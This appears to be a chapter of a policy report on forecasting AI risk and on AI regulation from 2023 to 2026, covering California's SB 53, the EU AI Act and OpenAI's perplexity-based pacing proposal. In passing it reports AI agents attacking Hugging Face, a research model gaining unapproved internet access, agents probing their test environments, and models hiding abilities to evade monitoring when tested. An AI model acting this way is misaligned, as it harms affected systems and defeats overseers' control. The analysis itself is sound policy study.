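In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the more accurate forecasters were about as worried about disasters by 2100 as the others. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers to the probabilities they had given for those disasters. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy on those questions therefore gives little guidance about whose estimate of the danger to adopt.

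This counts against two popular arguments. Underestimating AI's mathematical ability does not discredit a person's doubts that AI will destroy humanity, and predicting benchmark results correctly does not earn a person much extra trust about extinction. However, most of the 38 questions were not about AI, and the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. With so few questions and so little difference in accuracy, the study could easily have missed a modest connection between accuracy and views on extinction risk.

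*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which worried experts and sceptics looked together for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most. The worried experts gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe a 20% chance by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%. On average, they expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow this roughly 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

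That result makes sense if the two groups disagree mainly about what capable AI systems would do and whether people could stop them, rather than about how soon such systems will arrive. In that case, news about capabilities would leave most of the disagreement in place. Evidence about how AI systems tend to behave and how well safeguards work might narrow it more, which is one reason to study the incidents of 2026 as closely as the benchmark records.

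### Whether past errors justify wider safety margins

Todd found that nearly everyone except company leaders had underestimated AI progress over 18 months. Forecasts about AI need some upward correction for this tendency, as well as a margin for error because they may be wrong in either direction.

Forecasts of AI's abilities in programming, mathematics and hacking have mostly been too low, so people who relied on them should correct upwards. They should do this once and then check the correction, because it is easy to overcorrect, as Cotra did when she revised her forecast of time horizons in February 2026. A person who expects the next result to raise their risk estimate should raise it now. In the worked example, the sceptic's estimate rises to 8.8% if the result appears and falls to 2.0% if it doesn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these average 2.8%, the sceptic's starting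 estimate.

Forecasts of AI's effects on society have been wrong in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened on the predicted scale by September 2025, while few foresaw the harm that flattering chatbots would do to some users' mental health. They conclude that technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. These errors show that anyone who gives a narrow range for future harm is overconfident, but they don't show that the harm will be greater than people expect.

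The case for a safety margin depends on costs as well as errors in risk estimates. Suppose stronger containment for a test costs a company $1 million and would prevent an accident costing $50 million. The containment is worth buying if the chance of the accident is above 2%, so it can be worth buying even if managers think an accident is very unlikely. If the chance might be anywhere from 1% to 10%, more information would be useful, but waiting for it could be expensive.

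The margin matters more when safeguards take longer to build. If a safeguard takes a year to build and its designers assume time horizons will double every seven months, they will plan for agents with horizons 3.3 times as long as today's. If horizons double every 3.6 months instead, they will be ten times as long as today's by the time the safeguard is ready.

A sensible safety margin would therefore be widest where AI has repeatedly beaten forecasts and mistakes can do serious harm, which at present means hacking above all. It would be narrower for harms that also depend on slow changes in the physical world. Safety margins can also have drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a model that refuses to look for software flaws is useless to the people trying to fix them, while determined attackers can train their own model.

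## The case for regulation under each view, 2023 to 2026

A company that adopts a wide safety margin alone may lose customers to a rival that does not, so people who want such margins often ask governments to require them. Since 2023, lawmakers' responses have depended partly on how fast they expected AI to improve. By December 2026, three American states and the European Union had passed laws on the most capable models, but the US Congress had not.

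### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as should reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

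No laboratory paused. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause made little sense at the time, because nobody could have used the extra months well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent. He says that studying them to learn how to align later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

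That is a reasonable objection to the pause, but the letter also called for new regulators, outside audits and liability for harm caused by AI. Governments could have used the pause to put these in place, regardless of what the laboratories did during it.

That May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* argued that the most powerful systems need strong public oversight, and suggested that developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. The company returned to this idea in November 2026.

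### The turn against regulation

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share their safety test results. California's legislature went further in 2024 with State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest models.

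President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That summer Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it.

An article in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, links this turn to expectations about progress. It calls the AI 2027 scenario a marketing project and argues that AI research, like research on antibiotics and railways, was reaching the point where discoveries become rarer. If progress was slowing, rules written for superintelligence would impose costs and prevent little. The reasoning is sound, but the premise was wrong, because time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than they did before.

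People who expected fast progress adjusted their requests to what lawmakers would accept. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that most policymakers saw AI as the latest consumer app. Safety advocates therefore asked for measures that would make it easier to respond quickly later, such as transparency rules and limits on chip exports.

California's SB 53 came out of that compromise. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, seven weeks after GPT-5 disappointed many people. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill and gave up safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

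### Where the rules stand in December 2026

| Place | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| European Union (AI Act) | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
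| United States | No federal law on the most capable models | None |
| Britain | No dedicated AI bill | None yet |

Illinois has also passed a law of this kind. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute generally favours free markets but considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

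The European law has the widest reach. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, summarise its training data and follow copyright law. The extra duties in the table apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses one. California's threshold is ten times higher. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

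The attack on Hugging Face showed a gap in California's law. State officials said the attack did not meet the threshold for a report, according to Pho. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The vetoed SB 1047 would probably have required a report, because it covered any case where a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of serious harm. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

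California's lawmakers responded on 7 December with several new bills. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes AB 1 as an extension of SB 53. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is much more ambitious. It would limit the share of computing power that companies may use for AI research, and could lead to limits on AI capabilities. A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

Congress might override some state AI laws. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill with supporters in both parties, would impose a three-year block on state laws about AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced the bill yet.

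### Washington and London

Trump's statements changed quickly in the autumn of 2026, though his opposition to strict rules did not.

- On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026).
- On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The source is the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (October 2026).
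- In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026).
- On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Bloomberg reported this in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

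The first of these remarks is about how large the risk is, and the last is about what to do. Someone can take the risk seriously and still oppose strict rules for fear of losing to China. Trump had come close to this position by November. His government has also encouraged voluntary measures. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends outside evaluators inside AI companies, and that the United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

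Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) bases the compact on four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is used for good.

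The announcement says that AI is advancing "much faster than anyone expected". This is an exaggeration, because Cotra's January forecast of time horizons has been close so far, and AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred. Burnham's case does not depend on the claim, since a treaty can still be justified if some people foresaw the danger.

The compact has no agreed text. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated British law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home. If the talks stall, Britain could end up with neither an international agreement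 nor a dedicated law.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

If lawmakers act early, they may write rules for dangers that never appear, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for about 30 countries, calls this the evidence dilemma.

The dilemma gets worse as progress speeds up relative to lawmaking, because lawmakers then have to write rules for agents that nobody has seen. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about 18 months before it takes effect. In 18 months, time horizons grow sixfold if they double every seven months and 32-fold if they double every 3.6 months.

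SB 53 is an attempt to escape the dilemma by collecting evidence. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains the approach. Companies know the most about their models, so they design their own safeguards and publish the evidence for them, and the government checks their claims. Later laws can then draw on what the government learns. This works only if the important evidence reaches the government, but the most informative incident of the law's first year fell below the reporting threshold.

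The economist Joshua Gans had argued that governments should wait for evidence and then act decisively if harm was close. He thought that AI would become dangerous only by becoming powerful, and that a powerful AI would also be very useful, so he did not want to stop development because of hypothetical scenarios. After reading the investigators' account of the Hugging Face attack, he concluded in *It’s worse* (Gans, 2026) that the evidence had arrived much sooner than he had imagined, and he changed his mind.

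A policy of waiting works only if the first serious warning does little damage and governments have time to act afterwards. The attack did little damage, but governments may not have time to act, since Gans himself writes that "we don’t have good options for dealing with it." Waiting is therefore much safer if governments prepare in the meantime, for example by drafting emergency powers or training inspectors.

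Amodei argues that the break-in is evidence of catastrophic risk even though it injured no one, because a group of agents with the same inclinations and greater abilities could have done enormous damage. He worries that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Company leaders' forecasts have tended to come true late, but even a year's delay would leave little time to pass a law.

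### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different conclusion from uncertainty. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they prefer resilience (making society better able to withstand harm) to nonproliferation (limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI). They say that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, which is close to the purpose of SB 53.

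A hospital might fear that AI agents will break into its records. Nonproliferation would mean trying to keep capable agents away from attackers. Resilience would mean fixing the hospital's software, keeping backups and practising how to treat patients when the computers are down. Those steps also help against human hackers, so they are worth taking even if AI never becomes more dangerous than it is now.

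Britain is doing some of this. Its latest budget put £500 million into testing advanced AI, into cyber defences that use AI, and into protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A planned law would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. The government is also dealing with a recent attack on its Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham said investigations were still under way, but that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it.

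But resilience has limits, since the backups that protect a hospital's data can't protect people against a new disease. The argument against drastic measures also applies to resilience, because relying on it alone could make things much worse if AI is not a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan also weakened the case for regulating only how people use AI when they conceded that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, mostly ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

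Their view allows for regulation. They call the choice between regulation and innovation a "false tradeoff", and give drones as an example. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones in the United States, and the number of registered drones and certified pilots then rose rapidly because businesses knew what the law allowed. But they warn against crude categories. A law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk" would treat a program that reads scanned forms like one that rejects claims.

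### Costs and who benefits

City Journal cites an estimate by the economist Will Rinehart that complying with existing AI regulation costs between $4 billion and $177 billion. The top of that range is about 44 times the bottom, so the estimate is too imprecise to be of much use. It is also a poor guide to the cost of a law like SB 53 because, according to the article, current laws in California and Europe govern technology and data rather than AI specifically.

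Its point about small companies is stronger. Rinehart found that complying with one federal reporting rule might take a business up to 1,140 hours. At $200 an hour, that is $228,000, or 4.6% of revenue for a startup with $5 million in annual revenue and less than 0.05% for a company with $500 million. Such fixed costs protect established companies from new rivals. SB 53 largely avoids the problem by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

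Josh Marshall, who founded the political news site Talking Points Memo, makes a related charge in its article *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts*. He argues that a regulatory pause would partly lock in the leading laboratories' advantage. It would also let them earn money from ordinary AI products and put off expensive research while they prepared to sell shares to the public. Marshall still thinks that agents behave in ways their makers cannot predict, and that nobody should dismiss the safety concerns out of hand.

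A slowdown helps the leading companies if the rule limits how much every company may improve its models each year, because the order of the companies stays the same. If the rule instead sets a fixed level of capability that no company may pass, the leaders have to stop while the others catch up. Marshall's charge is therefore convincing against a yearly limit but much weaker against a fixed ceiling.

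Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's version of a slowdown. On 30 November the company announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it fits Marshall's suspicion better than the idea that slowing down is a great sacrifice.

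The media scholar Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei may be sincere but objects to letting companies set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside AI companies and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter only because the government can punish a bank. His argument shows that suspicion of companies' motives can be a reason for stronger regulation.

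### Rules that do not depend on a forecast

People who disagree about the speed of progress can still agree on a rule if it is worth its cost at either speed. As a made-up example, suppose a disaster caused by AI agents would cost $100 billion, and that its probability is 1% if progress is slow and 10% if it is fast, the figures used earlier for the sceptic. Suppose also that an incident-reporting rule would lower that probability by a twentieth, and a limit on capability would halve it.

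| Rule | Cost | Benefit if progress is slow | Benefit if progress is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $20 million | $50 million | $500 million |
| Limit on capability | $2 billion | $500 million | $5 billion |

Reporting is justified under either view. The limit is justified only for someone who gives fast progress more than a one-in-three chance. A sceptic who gives it a 20% chance should oppose the limit, but should support it if a surprise raises that estimate to 86%. Mowshowitz changed his mind in roughly this way. He endorses SB 27 but writes that he would not have supported such a bill a year earlier. He supports it now because he thinks AI could be improving itself within a year.

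Incident reporting is the rule most clearly justified under either view, because it produces evidence that both sides can use. If sceptics are right, the reports will be few and minor. The reporting threshold has to be low enough to include near misses, but not so low that officials receive more trivial reports than they can handle. According to Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide how to sort incident reports.

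Outside testing should appeal even to people who think AI is mostly hype, since it is the obvious way to check a company's claims. But companies still control much of what outsiders can publish. When METR assessed Anthropic's research in October, the company could redact anything not already public. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings relied on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. A law could go further and require that a regulator receive the full report, which would protect trade secrets without letting the company alone decide what officials see.

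Under liability law, a company pays only if its system causes harm, so the burden on companies depends on how dangerous their systems turn out to be. But a company worth $10 billion cannot pay for $100 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. Victims also have to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face could not at first tell whose agents had attacked it. Liability therefore works better if the law also requires companies to keep records that link agents to their operators.

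A pause or a cap on research has immediate drawbacks, while its benefit depends on how much danger lies ahead. The normal-technology view and the hype view therefore both lead people to oppose such measures, while Christiano wants companies to immediately stop improving their algorithms.

### Limits tied to measured capability

A rule that takes effect only when AI reaches a stated level of capability could narrow the disagreement. A sceptic who expects slow progress should expect such a rule to impose little burden, because it would rarely apply. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 is an attempt at this.

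OpenAI had already paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI decided on both pauses after agents had misbehaved, and it had no rule for when to stop. Between the two pauses, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and predicted that laboratories would slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

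In November Pachocki suggested basing a common rule on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and can be calculated directly from its pretraining loss. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks this is better than limiting computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently. California and the European Union both define the most powerful models by computing power, so their laws could fail to cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

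On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their proposal, limits on how far AI may exceed human ability could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They argue that the rules must be shared because a cautious company otherwise falls behind, and say that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

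Anthropic's Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the data but saw three problems with basing a limit on loss, the most serious being that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. In one of his examples, reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on a general measure of capability, against o3's 149. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

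Companies could also cheat. Kaplan thinks a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). Because loss is an average over all tokens, a few very low probabilities can raise it a lot. If one token in 500 contained a Z and the model gave each one a probability of one in a million, its loss would rise by roughly 0.025. OpenAI's loss fell by only 0.022 a year before 2026, so this trick could hide about a year of progress at the old pace. An inspector would notice a missing letter, but might not notice a subtler version of the trick.

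Kaplan still worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning if the limit covered only pretraining. He considers reinforcement learning the riskier stage, and Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents. OpenAI's finding that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their test environment supports his view.

These objections count against using loss alone, which Pachocki had not proposed. He had also acknowledged that loss misses progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing and could be part of a larger set of rules.

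Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure. A model that recognises it is being tested can hide its ability to evade monitoring. Even with unusual access, METR found that the evidence on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic was open to several interpretations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power.

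A limit on research effort is also hard to define. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that a regulator could count everything an AI company does as work on capability. That would be impossible to evade, but it would also restrict safety research. Any narrower definition gives companies a reason to relabel their work, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless activities than miss important ones. SB 27 would need a definition of capability work to be enforceable.

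In his November essay, Amodei suggests a rule that avoids some of these difficulties. Companies would be legally required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. If a company would otherwise finish a new model every 90 days and put it to work at once, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by at most 16%, while a 90-day wait could double it. An inspector can check a date more easily than a level of intelligence. But the wait would apply to weak and strong models alike, so its value depends heavily on whether AI is close to improving itself.

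In the earlier example, a limit that halved the risk was worth $5 billion if progress was fast. If companies evaded the limit and it removed only a tenth of the risk, it would be worth $1 billion, which is half its cost, so even someone certain of fast progress should oppose it.
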